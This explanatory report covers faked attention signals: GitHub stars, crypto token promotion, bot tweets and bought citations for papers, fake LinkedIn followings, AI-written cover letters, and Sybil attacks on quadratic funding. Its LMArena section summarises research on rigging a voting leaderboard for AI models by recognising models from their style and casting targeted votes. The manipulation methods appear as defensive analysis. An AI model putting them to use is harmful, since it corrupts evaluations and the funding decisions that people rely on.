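Investors check more than most developers do before they commit. Unusual Ventures tells founders to expect investors to call users at well-known companies and ask how they use the software. A founder with bought stars might get a meeting and then fail this check. The main harm would then be the investor's wasted time and the meeting that an honest startup didn't get. But a seed-stage startup may have no such users to call, and Segall says stars are often enough evidence of interest at that stage.

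No study has followed startups with fake stars to see whether they raised more money. Conti and colleagues didn't look at fake stars, He and colleagues didn't look at funding, and Shen and colleagues looked at downloads. The claim that startups buy stars to impress investors comes from news reports and blog posts. It is plausible, since investors do look at stars and some startup products appear in StarScout's results, but this evidence doesn't show that buying stars helped startups raise money.

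Press articles sometimes calculate a return on bought stars. An article reposted by Saxena describes a shop that sold 1,000 stars for $64, of which 75% survived. At that rate, a founder could reach Redpoint's seed median for about $243, an apparent return of about 10,000 to one on a seed round of $2.4 million. The calculation shows how cheap stars are, but it attributes the whole investment to them and ignores the team, the product and the market. It also leaves out the founders who bought stars and raised no money, and the legal risk of misleading investors.

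### Signals in financial markets

Traders in public markets also use online activity, including the mood of social media posts about companies. In *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?*, Akimitsu and Hounyo (2026) found that Twitter sentiment is a less reliable signal for foreign companies listed in the US than for American ones. Their model includes automated accounts that post without knowing anything about the company, but their data can't separate these from other noise. They attribute the difference mainly to a shortage of posts from investors in the companies' home countries, so the study is not evidence that bots mislead traders.

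More direct evidence comes from Pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a cryptocurrency token within seconds. Buyers see a small card with the token's name, market value and description, and can read other users' replies. They have little other information, and nobody interviews the founder. About 98.6% of tokens never attract enough buying to get a listing on a public exchange.

Long and Huang (2026), in *Manufactured Authenticity*, analysed 996,834 Pump.fun tokens launched between January 2024 and April 2026 by 50,895 wallets (cryptocurrency accounts), each of which had launched at least 15. They scored every token's description for repetitive wording and stock promotional phrases, such as "Welcome to the future of". Tokens with more template-like descriptions drew more replies, but their ownership was no more widely spread. The number of replies was therefore a poor indicator of how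 many people had invested.

They also sorted the wallets into four groups by how fast they launched tokens and what they wrote about them. In a sample of 4,000 tokens, a few large holders owned more of the supply when the token came from a mass launcher, low-effort launcher or heavy template user than when it came from a wallet with more varied descriptions. This matters to buyers because a large holder can push the price down by selling.

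These findings don't show that bots or language models were responsible, or that the replies were fake. People write clichés too, and Long and Huang say their score measures wording, not who or what wrote it. Someone with several wallets could distort even the ownership figures through a Sybil attack. Some trading bots use reply and holder counts to decide what to buy, so inflated counts could bring in money without persuading any people.

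As a remedy, Long and Huang propose "authenticity disclosure", in which the platform would show users how the activity behind a signal came about, without having to decide whether a bot produced it or whether anyone meant to deceive. On Pump.fun, a token's card could show that its creator had launched 400 other tokens, that the creator's wallet was three days old, or that most of the early buying came from a few related wallets.

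Shen and colleagues similarly suggest that GitHub could display how quickly a project's stars arrived and how old the accounts behind them are. In their experiment, all the bought stars came from accounts created around 20 April 2023, about three weeks before the purchase, and a chart of account ages would have made that obvious. Such a display would also spare GitHub from accusing a project on statistical evidence alone. Sellers could switch to older accounts, but these cost more. According to the article that Saxena reposted, stars from accounts that are years old cost 80 to 90 cents each, compared with 3 to 10 cents for stars from new, empty accounts.

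## What happens to research attention when mentions, citations and votes can be faked?

Tweets, citations and votes help determine which papers people read and which AI models they try. Anyone with a script or a few hundred dollars can inflate some of these counts. Automated accounts write a large share of the tweets about papers in some fields, and citations sell for a few dollars each. There is much less evidence that inflated counts change what scientists cite or whom universities hire.

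### The counts researchers use

A paper's citation count is the number of later works that list it in their references. The usual summary of a researcher's citations is the h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Citations take years to build up, so some publishers and funders also look at altmetrics, scores based on online mentions. The best known, the Altmetric Attention Score, combines mentions in newspapers, blogs and social media. Tweets usually dominate this score, as Branch, Cȏté and colleagues (2024) note in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*.

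AI researchers can also look at downloads and likes on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, and at public leaderboards that rank models by votes. Many papers come with code on GitHub, and authors can buy stars for it. Download counts are probably just as easy to inflate, since Shen and colleagues used a script to inflate them for Python packages.

### Automated tweets about papers

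For *Tweets as impact indicators*, Haustein, Bowman and colleagues (2014) searched Twitter in May 2014 for accounts that mentioned arXiv, a site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before publication. They found 47 that tweeted links to papers automatically. These accounts had written 9% of the 50,068 tweets about a set of papers from 2012, even though most of the accounts didn't exist until after that year. One mathematics professor ran 32 of the accounts. Most of the 47 announced every new paper in a subject, to an average of 35 followers.

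An early version of Botometer did not help find these accounts. It rated only three of the 51 accounts in the sample as more likely to be bots than humans, and it gave one of its two highest scores to an account whose owner chose papers by hand.

*The Botization of Science?* (Arroyo-Machado, Herrera-Viedma and Torres-Salinas, 2023) covers 51 million Twitter mentions of papers published between 2017 and 2021. Only 0.23% of the accounts were classed as bots, but they wrote 11.5% of the original tweets. Their share was 39.4% in mathematics and about 3% in the social sciences and humanities. For 37% of the mathematics papers that had any tweets, every tweet came from a bot. The study looked only for openly automated accounts, so bots that pose as people would add to these figures.

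Most of these accounts aren't trying to deceive anyone, but they distort altmetrics because raw tweet counts include automatic announcements as if they showed interest. A feed that announces every paper in a subject adds one tweet to each, so their ranking within the subject doesn't change. But if mathematics has such a feed and history doesn't, a mathematics paper will look more discussed than a history paper with the same number of human tweets. Feeds that search for keywords also favour some papers within a subject, because they tweet only the ones that match.

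### Do tweets lead to citations?

Papers with more tweets tend to have more citations. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* found this among 1,599 papers, and *The Use of Twitter by Medical Journals*, a review, lists six studies that found a positive relationship and two that found none. Tweets might bring in readers who later cite the paper, or important papers might attract both tweets and citations, which Branch and colleagues call the "good papers are good" explanation. Researchers have run several randomised trials to find out which explanation is right.

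*Intention to Tweet* (Davis, 2020) describes a trial in which Luc and colleagues randomly assigned 112 papers from chest surgery journals to a Twitter campaign or to no promotion. One of the researchers tweeted four papers a day for two weeks, and 11 colleagues with a combined 52,893 followers retweeted them. A year later, the tweeted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others.

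Davis then reconstructed the dataset from an appendix to an earlier paper. His results, reported in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020), were 5.5 citations for the tweeted papers and 4.9 for the others after about 2.4 years, a gap that chance could easily produce. Citations accumulate, so a gap of 2.4 citations after one year could shrink to 0.6 only if the untweeted papers later caught up. His list of papers also included 19 editorials and reviews, which the researchers said they had excluded. Luc and colleagues stand by their study, but according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2020) they refused to share their data, citing intellectual property rights. Davis offered his data to anyone who asked, which makes his reanalysis easier to trust. Altmetric lists 10,035 X users who shared the original paper.

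Branch and colleagues designed their trial to resemble ordinary tweeting. Eleven life scientists, who averaged about 15,000 followers, each chose one journal. Ten times, a coordinator randomly picked five new papers from each journal. The scientist tweeted about one and not the other four, which gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

In the five journals with daily data, the tweeted papers had nearly four times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet. Three years later, they had about twice as many tweets as the controls, though the experimenters had written only one per paper. The differences in citations were not statistically significant. The tweeted papers averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar and 8.6 on Web of Science, a more selective database, compared with 12.0 and 8.0 for the controls.

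The trial was too small to rule out a modest gain. Branch and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 330 tweeted papers to detect a 12% rise in Google Scholar citations. But each tweet led to only about 18 clicks on the paper. To produce 1.4 extra citations, about one in 13 of the people who clicked would have had to cite it, unless the other tweets brought in many more readers.

The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt the original result of Luc and colleagues. If that result is right, differences between the two trials might explain why their findings conflict. A network of journal delegates promoting a paper together may suggest that the paper is important, while a single scientist's tweet looks routine. Branch and colleagues also compared papers from the same journal and month, and counted citations exactly three years after each tweet.

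Most other trials also found little or no effect on citations. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* found slightly fewer citations for the promoted papers. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* covered 162 papers. The promoted papers had a median Altmetric score of 4, compared with 1 for the rest, but both groups had a median of one citation. The table adds three trials that Branch and colleagues reviewed.

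| Papers in the trial | Promotion | Citations for promoted papers against controls |
|---|---|---|
| 112 in chest surgery | One tweet and its retweets | 3.1 against 0.7 after one year, or 5.5 against 4.9 after 2.4 years in the reanalysis |
| 550 in the life sciences | One tweet from a scientist with many followers | 13.4 against 12.0 after three years, not significant |
| 177 in neurosurgery | One post from the journal | 5.35 against 7.09 after two years, not significant |
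| 130 in public health | The journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65 after two years, not significant |
| 694 in cardiology | Tweets and 24 hours of free access | 12% more, not significant in a reanalysis |
| 48 in headache research | Press releases, graphics and posts on many sites | 11–19% more after two years, depending on the database |

Machine learning may be different, because a few accounts that recommend new papers have large followings among researchers. In *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) compared papers that two such accounts had shared with similar papers that they hadn't. The shared papers had a median citation count two to three times as high. The study wasn't randomised, so the gap may partly reflect the accounts' skill at picking good papers. But their recommendations could also have more effect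 than the tweets in Branch's trial, because accounts as large as those in the trial typically have as many followers among the general public, who don't write papers, as among scientists.

The accounts in all of these studies had real readers. A bot that nobody follows is unlikely to do better, so buying fake tweets for a paper probably won't bring it more citations. The tweets might still impress an evaluator who looks at the altmetric score.

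### Citations for sale

Someone who wants more citations can buy them directly. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* with an invented researcher at an invented university. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers about fake news that cited only one another, and uploaded them to three sites that host papers without peer review. Google Scholar, Google's academic search engine, soon listed the researcher as the 36th most cited person in the field of "Fake News", with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. One of the sites later deleted the papers, but the citations stayed.

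Next, they paid a company $300 for 50 more citations. The citations came from five papers, four after 33 days and the fifth after 40. Four of the papers appeared in the same special issue of a journal that mainly covered chemistry. Two of the five didn't cite any of their listed references in the main text.

The researchers had given the company ten papers to promote, so presumably each of the five citing papers cited all ten. That would raise a new author's h-index from 0 to 5. Reaching an h-index of h from 0 takes h² citations if they are spread evenly over h papers, so an h-index of 10 would take 100 citations, which the same company sold for $500. An established researcher with several papers just short of the next threshold would need far fewer citations to raise their h-index by one.

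In *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, Richardson (2025) describes an advertisement from April 2025 that offered 100 citations for $300, half the price per citation that Ibrahim and colleagues had paid. The profile of an apparent client showed 135 citations in 2023 and 1,223 in 2024. Many of the citing papers came from two sham journals, one of which had published an article on ChatGPT dated 2015. PhilPapers, a philosophy index that listed both journals, removed their articles within a week of Richardson's post. Richardson wrote that Google had left in place the bought citations that he and others had exposed a year earlier. The weakness had been public since 2013, when Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas reported in *The Google Scholar Experiment* that they had raised researchers' counts with false papers.

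Nobody has a reliable figure for how many citations are bought. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1.6 million profiles and found 114 with highly irregular patterns, but they looked only for extreme cases. In a single year, one scientist received 45 citations from each of 45 papers, or 2,025 in all. Ibrahim and colleagues propose the c²-index as a warning sign. It is the largest number n such that n papers each cite the researcher at least n times. The five most suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45, while the highest score among 900 randomly chosen profiles was 25. Sellers could keep a client's score low by spreading the citations over more papers, but they would have to produce those papers.

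*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the suspected sellers. The researchers collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a social network for academics, and found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. Papers in these groups supplied 22 of one author's 27 citations and 224 of another's 436. The researchers captured only about a quarter of the references, so some lists may match only in the part they saw. Still, it would be hard to explain as coincidence that half of someone's citations come from such papers.

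A suspicious citation doesn't show who arranged it. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a set of apparently AI-rewritten papers, credited to authors who don't exist, that repeatedly cited the same few people. The person who gained most denied any involvement and said he had reported the papers. One of the researchers who found them pointed out that someone could also plant fake citations to discredit a colleague. According to *Fake publications in biomedical science*, companies that write and sell academic papers also bribe editors by offering to cite their journals.

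Language models also produce references to papers that don't exist, which usually add nothing to a real researcher's citation count. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' association ALPSP, reports that one in 277 papers in the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one fabricated reference, up from one in 458 in 2025. These figures therefore don't measure how many citations people buy.

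Researchers have a reason to buy citations if evaluators look at them. Ibrahim and colleagues emailed over 30,000 academics at ten leading universities, and most of those who replied said they consider citations when evaluating candidates. Over 60% of this group got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. However, fewer than 2% of the academics replied, and those with strong views about citations may have been more likely to do so.

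### Votes on AI models

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote.

A high rank brings a chatbot model publicity, and researchers use the scores to measure ability. *CogManip* (2026), a study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, used scores from May 2026 to check whether more capable models were more manipulative.

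The site turns votes into ratings with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that the first beats the second is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of the time. The site calculates the set of ratings that best fits all the votes so far.

Hiding the models' names keeps voters from following the crowd, so the information cascades that affect star counts can't start. It also stops a company's supporters from simply voting for its model, unless they can recognise the model by its style. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that simple software could do this with over 95% accuracy for most of the models tested.

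In simulated attacks based on records of past votes, moving one of the top five models to another place in the top five took between 163 and 3,756 hostile votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. But the attacker could use a vote only when the target model happened to appear, so casting those votes required submitting about 206,000 prompts.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found an approach that needs fewer votes. The site fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can slightly change the target's rank, and an attacker can use every comparison. In their simulations, this raised some models' ranks with only hundreds of votes. Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, so their figures should be compared with Huang and colleagues' prompt counts, which start at 10,000. The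 targets also differed. One group's main figures cover the top five models, while the other's main demonstration promoted a small model, Phi-3-small.

When models are closely ranked, even a small attack can be worthwhile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of the votes could change which models ranked highest. It also cites a study in which some voters' careless clicks shifted rankings, so a leaderboard can be wrong even without an attack.

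Both groups of researchers warned the site in 2024. It already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, checks for malicious users, and a filter for votes where an answer revealed the model's name. Working with Huang and colleagues, it began adding logins and tests to tell humans from software. Voting limits are only as effective as a site's ability to stop one person from opening many accounts. If each account could submit 50 prompts a day, 137 accounts could submit 206,000 prompts in about a month.

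When Huang and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, the site said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings. The figures in that paper, like those of Min and colleagues, are estimates of what an attack would require.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that the text leaderboard had over 5 million votes and about 300 models by November 2026. The coding and search leaderboards have about 100,000 votes each, so according to the paper, an attack on them would probably need fewer votes. Someone choosing a model for programming may therefore be relying on one of the easier rankings to manipulate. The paper also examines ways to shift a ranking by influencing which models and prompts are compared, which checks on voters alone may not stop.

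### What reformers ask of evaluators

Two international agreements ask universities and funders to rely less on numbers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), drafted in 2012, advises them not to judge individual papers or people by journal-based measures, such as a journal's average citation rate. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which grew out of a 2022 agreement in Europe, commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgment, with peer review at the centre, and to abandoning inappropriate uses of the h-index and journal averages.

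Neither agreement forbids evaluators from looking at citation counts. DORA even encourages researchers to present measures for individual papers as evidence of the papers' impact, and automated accounts and citation sellers inflate these measures. DORA also asks metrics suppliers to define manipulation and say what they will do about it.

Ibrahim and colleagues want databases to publish warning signs such as the c²-index and to let users filter citations by where they come from. Richardson would have Google Scholar remove citation counts from researchers' profiles. That would make bought citations less useful, but committees that want a number could turn to another database, such as Scopus. Scopus is more selective, but the company that sold citations to Ibrahim and colleagues claimed that its papers would appear in journals, some of which Scopus also covers.

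None of these studies traces a job, grant or prize to faked attention. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that citations are for sale and that evaluators look at them, but they didn't follow the careers of any buyers. Erdoğan and colleagues identified authors who gained citations, but didn't establish whether those authors had paid for them or benefited from them. A hiring committee can leave suspicious citations out of its assessment and read the candidate's papers without determining who paid for the citations.

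## What happens to hiring and sponsorship based on an online following?

Sponsors pay to reach a person's online followers, so each fake follower means one fewer person reached. Employers usually want to know whether an applicant can do the job, and a large following is only a hint of that. There is little direct evidence on how much fake followings change who gets work or sponsorship. The best evidence on what happens when a hiring signal becomes easy to produce is about cover letters.

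### What employers see

On LinkedIn, an employer can see an applicant's connections, followers and recommendations. LinkedIn reports that members who have verified their identity or workplace get 50% more engagement on their posts and close to 90% more profile views. But people who post a lot or are looking for work have more reason to verify, so verification may not cause the difference. The figures also don't show whether extra views lead to job offers.

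What people write about themselves may help employers even less. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly everyone on LinkedIn mentions leadership, teamwork and communication, but few mention the technical skills that companies ask for. If good and bad applicants are equally likely to list teamwork, seeing it doesn't help an employer tell them apart.

Researchers could measure the effect of a following by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the number of followers or stars. Neither the studies of fake GitHub stars nor LinkedIn's figures on verification are based on such an experiment.

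### Stars on a developer's CV

Some developers reportedly fake their GitHub profiles to compete for jobs, a claim that He and colleagues attribute to Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues used decoys to collect 1,023 accounts from the black market for GitHub promotion, then trained software on them and found 63,872 more suspected accounts from 2015 to 2019. The totals count accounts that gave out fake engagement, not developers who received it, so they don't show how many job applicants cheat.

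StarScout would also miss an applicant who buys a single batch of 50 stars for a personal project, because the purchase would fall below its threshold for a campaign. Fifty stars would hardly matter to a startup, but they could make a student's project stand out from others with two or three.

Even genuine stars are weak evidence about an applicant, because people give them to projects, not to individual contributors. Someone who corrected a spelling mistake in a famous project can truthfully claim to have contributed to it. An employer can check the code to see who wrote what, but may not have time to do this for every applicant.

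### Fake profiles on LinkedIn

LinkedIn publishes counts of the fake accounts it stops. The table uses figures collected in *LinkedIn Removed 200 Million Bots. Here's What That Means for Advertisers*, an article by Fraud Blocker, which sells protection against fake clicks.

| First half of | Blocked at registration | Restricted before anyone reported them | Removed after reports |
|---|---|---|---|
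| 2019 | 19.5 million | 2.0 million | 67,400 |
| 2021 | 11.6 million | 3.7 million | 85,700 |
| 2023 | 42.5 million | 15.1 million | 196,000 |
| 2025 | 61.2 million | 22.2 million | 385,900 |

The 200 million fake accounts in the article's title are supposed to be the total for 2024, but the article's figures for that year add up to 187 million. LinkedIn blocked 151 million of those at registration, so no employer could have seen them. The other 36 million or so got onto the site, at least briefly.

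As with Facebook's removals, the rise could mean more fakes or better detection. Many of the accounts also have nothing to do with hiring. LinkedIn sued the company ProAPIs, alleging that it had created millions of fake accounts to copy members' data. In its complaint, LinkedIn said it routinely blocked these accounts within hours (Smalley, 2026, *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*).

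Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn, in its disclosures under EU law, said it detected 46% more inauthentic activity in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. LinkedIn has also been trying to stop "engagement pods", groups whose members comment on one another's posts. Pods can make someone look influential without any bots or fake accounts.

Fake profiles can matter to employers when they claim a link to a reputable company. Madhyamam's *LinkedIn bot war* reported that the number of profiles listing Apple as their employer fell from 576,562 to 284,991 in one purge some years ago. Fraudsters can also make a profile plausible by copying a real person's career. Fraud Blocker cites a 2022 news report about North Koreans who did this to apply for jobs at cryptocurrency companies.

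Posts on LinkedIn have become weaker evidence of expertise too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, cites a study in which Pangram, a maker of AI-detection software, flagged 40% of long posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. The opinions may still be the members' own, but an employer can no longer assume that someone who posts a fluent explanation of a subject could have written it without AI.

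### What sponsors lose

Influencers are people whom companies pay to promote products to their followers. Reliable estimates of how many of those followers are fake are hard to find, and many of the available figures come from companies that sell audits. Moore found in 2023 that Instagram was disclosing nothing about its fake accounts, so outsiders have had little to check those figures against. An audit that looks only for bots will also miss real people who are paid to follow.

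Even an accurate figure for the share of followers who are fake wouldn't show how much sponsors lose. Suppose two influencers each have 100,000 followers, and a sponsor pays each of them $1,000, or $10 per thousand followers. One of them bought 40,000 of theirs. The sponsor has paid $2,000 to reach 160,000 people. At the same rate, that should have cost $1,600, so the sponsor has lost $400.

Now suppose sponsors know that a fifth of all followers are fake but can't tell whose. They cut the rate to $8, and each influencer gets $800. The sponsors pay $1,600 for an audience worth $1,600, so they lose nothing overall. The honest influencer loses $200, and the one who bought followers gains it. Some estimates multiply total spending by the fake share, which overstates the sponsors' loss if they already expect fakes.

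Many genuine followers don't see a sponsored post either. Social Media Today calculates that about 30% of LinkedIn's members in the EU actively use the site. At that rate, 10,000 genuine followers would include about 3,000 active users. Followers are probably more active than the average member, but a sponsor would still do better to ask how many people saw earlier posts, or to pay for sales instead of followers.

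### When cover letters became cheap

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for small jobs by submitting a price and a short cover letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. The site records clicks, so they could estimate how long applicants spent reading the job post and writing the letter. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the average time was about a minute and a half.

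A language model scored each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the writer had read and understood the job post. A letter almost identical to another by the same freelancer got no points for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, employers favoured application letters tailored to the job. A tailoring score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Employers couldn't see how long a freelancer had spent on a letter, but tailoring was a useful sign of it, because letters with higher scores generally took longer to write. Freelancers who took longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

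In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave paying members a button that wrote cover letters for them. Letters written with this tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. The AI-written letters that took longer scored lower.

From March to July 2024, the same improvement of one standard deviation was worth only $14.85 to employers, a drop of 42%. The scores also no longer predicted five-star completion, though that test covered only 1,659 hires. The letters' scores varied more than before, but employers gave less weight to the differences.

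Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found evidence against this kind of signalling in a similar market. To allow for another explanation, Galdin and Silbert also scored general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for tailoring, but the data did not show that they would pay more for those general qualities.

This evidence doesn't show whether employers ended up hiring worse people. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, using Spence's theory of costly signals, and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

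Able freelancers lost out partly because they tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't win jobs by lowering their prices. Other facts that employers could see, such as reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Average wages fell by 5%, and freelancers as a group were worse off. Employers gained very slightly because they paid less for the less able freelancers they hired.

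The simulation is more extreme than what happened, since letters in 2024 still had more than half their old value to employers. The researchers also inferred freelancers' ability from their prices and effort rather than testing their work. They deliberately left out other effects of language models, such as helping weaker programmers write better code.

### How a follower count differs from a cover letter

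Follower counts and cover letters lose their value as signals when anyone can get an impressive one for almost nothing. But there are several reasons not to apply the 19% and 14% figures to follower counts.

A follower count is supposed to reflect other people's interest, so an applicant who buys followers is faking that interest. A cover letter comes from the applicant, who may mean every word and do the job well even if a chatbot wrote it.

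Freelancer.com also offered its letter-writing tool openly, and employers almost certainly knew about ChatGPT's release. Platforms forbid buying followers, so many people won't do it. Follower counts may therefore keep more of their value on average than the letters did, but they may also put people who follow the rules at a disadvantage. Employers may also be slower to discount the counts, since there has been no obvious event from which they could learn that fake followers have become common.

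A letter that took 90 seconds was useful to employers mostly as a sign of something else, whereas a genuine following can be valuable in itself if the job is to publicise a product. Fake followers then deprive the employer of part of what it is paying for, as they do a sponsor.

### What employers turn to instead

As employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to applicants' letters, they gave more to reputation. The site ranks applicants mostly by their past performance and reputation on the site. Before ChatGPT, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much to an applicant as a price cut of $27.96. By 2024 it was worth $46.24. The change was sensible, because reputation predicted in both periods whether a freelancer would complete the job and get five stars, but it also gives freelancers more reason to fake their ratings.

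The change is bad for newcomers, who have no reputation on the site. Before ChatGPT, they could partly make up for this with two minutes of careful writing. The average job also attracted more applications in the later period (63, up from 29), but Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered only about 17 of them, up from 12. An employer may never read a good letter from someone near the bottom of the list.

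Employers can also ask for referrals, which are harder to fake than followers but favour people who already have contacts. LinkedIn is testing a similar system, in which verified members confirm that they worked or studied with someone, but not how well that person did. A person with enough confirmations gets a badge. According to *LinkedIn додає нові інструменти для боротьби з фальшивими профілями* (Сизов, 2026), members who vouch for someone must have been connected to that person for at least a year and use two-factor login.

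This could help honest applicants whose former colleagues use LinkedIn, but it does less for those who are self-taught or whose colleagues never joined. Mauricio's *LinkedIn implements new detection measures to combat AI content and fake profiles* reports that LinkedIn has also extended its verification filters to job applications. About 115 million of its 1.3 billion members have verified their identity or workplace. An employer who considered only verified members would exclude more than 90% of the membership, most of whom are presumably honest.

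Work samples and live tests are fairer to capable people without contacts, because employers can judge the work itself. But a chatbot may do a take-home task for applicants, just as it may write their cover letters, so employers who want to know what applicants can do unaided have to watch them work.

Testing 63 applicants for half an hour each would take more than 31 hours, which is too long for a job that pays about $108, the average winning bid in the later period. Testing five would take two and a half hours, but the employer would first have to choose the five. If the employer chooses them by reputation, contacts or followers, an able newcomer may never get to take the test.

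## What happens to grants and royalties shared out by counting?

Employers and sponsors can ignore a count they don't trust, but some grants and royalties use a formula that converts the count directly into money. Anyone who can fake the count gets paid without persuading anyone.

### Quadratic funding

A foundation that wants to pay for free software may not know which projects people value. If it holds a vote, a project that matters a great deal to a few people would lose, because votes don't show how much each person cares. If it matches donations dollar for dollar, one donor who gives $10,000 would direct as much of the foundation's money as 1,000 donors who give $10 each.

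Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a different formula, now known as quadratic funding. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

Donors' own money covers part of what a project gets, and the sponsor's matching pool covers the rest. The table shows how much a project gets when different numbers of people give it a total of $100.

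| Donors | Each gives | Project's funding | Share from the matching pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 4 | $25 | $400 | $300 |
| 25 | $4 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 100 | $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The formula steeply rewards breadth of support because people tend to give too little to things that everyone can use for free. Each donor gets only a small part of the benefit. In the last row, one more cent from any donor would raise the project's funding by about a dollar. A donor who gets one cent of benefit from each extra dollar of funding would therefore just about break even by giving that cent. A hundred such donors together get a dollar of benefit from that extra dollar, so the project has reached the point where more money would cost more than it was worth. Buterin and colleagues prove that the formula leads selfish donors to this point under standard economic assumptions.

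They also assume that the sponsor can "verifiably distinguish among and identify" the donors. Online, that is often the hardest part.

### Splitting one donation over many accounts

If one person opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each, the project is due $10,000, as if it had 100 supporters. Splitting a donation equally over k accounts multiplies the project's funding by k. If the donor also owns the project, they get the $100 back, so the attack costs only the price of the accounts.

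In practice the attacker gets less, because matching pools are limited. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) points out that the formula will usually call for more money than the pool contains. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that adopted quadratic funding mainly to support open-source software, usually has $50,000 to $200,000 to share out in each round. It calculates the subsidy each project is due under the formula, then scales all the subsidies so that they add up to the pool (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, 2025).

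Suppose a round has a pool of $100,000, and the honest projects are due subsidies of $188,100 in total. The attacker's project is due $9,900, which is 5% of the combined $198,000, so it gets $5,000 of the pool and leaves $95,000 for the honest projects. Most Gitcoin rounds also cap the percentage of the pool that any one project can take, and organisers vet projects before a round begins. A cap limits how much an attacker can take through one project, but a 10% cap would not reduce the attacker's share in this example.

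Gitcoin developed an identity check called Gitcoin Passport to make this kind of attack harder. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), users link one or more social media accounts and pay some cryptocurrency tokens, and they can raise their identity score by staking tokens, which means locking them up as a deposit. The aim is to get as close as possible to one account per person, but an imperfect check can still be useful. The attacker in the example earned an average of $50 per account, so the attack would lose money if each convincing identity cost more than that. With a larger pool, identities would have to cost more to deter the attack.

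### Discounts for donors who act together

Gitcoin can also reduce the match for donors who seem connected. This works because the whole subsidy comes from pairs of donors. Multiplied out, the formula gives the sum of the contributions plus 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for every pair of donors i and j. In the attack, 100 accounts make 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, which gives the $9,900 subsidy.

A pairwise discount, which Buterin suggested, reduces the subsidy for each pair of donors who tend to support the same projects. If it cut the subsidy for every pair in the attack by 90%, the total would drop from $9,900 to $990. The sponsor wouldn't need to know whether the accounts belonged to one person, a group of friends or strangers with the same tastes. An attacker could make the accounts look less alike by having each donate to other projects too, but wouldn't get that money back.

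Other researchers have tried to identify the fake accounts. *New Online Communities* (2023) proposes training a neural network to do this from the pattern of who votes for what. But this requires deciding which accounts are fake, and bot detectors often get this wrong.

Miller and colleagues designed connection-oriented quadratic funding, a discount based on connections between donors. In its first year and a half, 89% of Gitcoin's grant rounds used it, and it distributed just over $4 million. In the researchers' simulations, it produced more total benefit than the original formula when donors cared about one another. Its adoption shows that the people running the rounds preferred it, but these results don't show how much money fake donors had been taking or how much of that the discount saved.

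### When the donors are real

Identity checks can't stop real people from working together. Suppose ten developers each have $100 to give. If each gives it all to their own project, every project gets $100 and no subsidy. If they each give $10 to all ten projects, every project is due (10√10)², or $1,000, and all ten developers would still pass any identity check. A pairwise discount would reduce their gain, but it would also penalise ten honest donors who happened to like the same ten projects.

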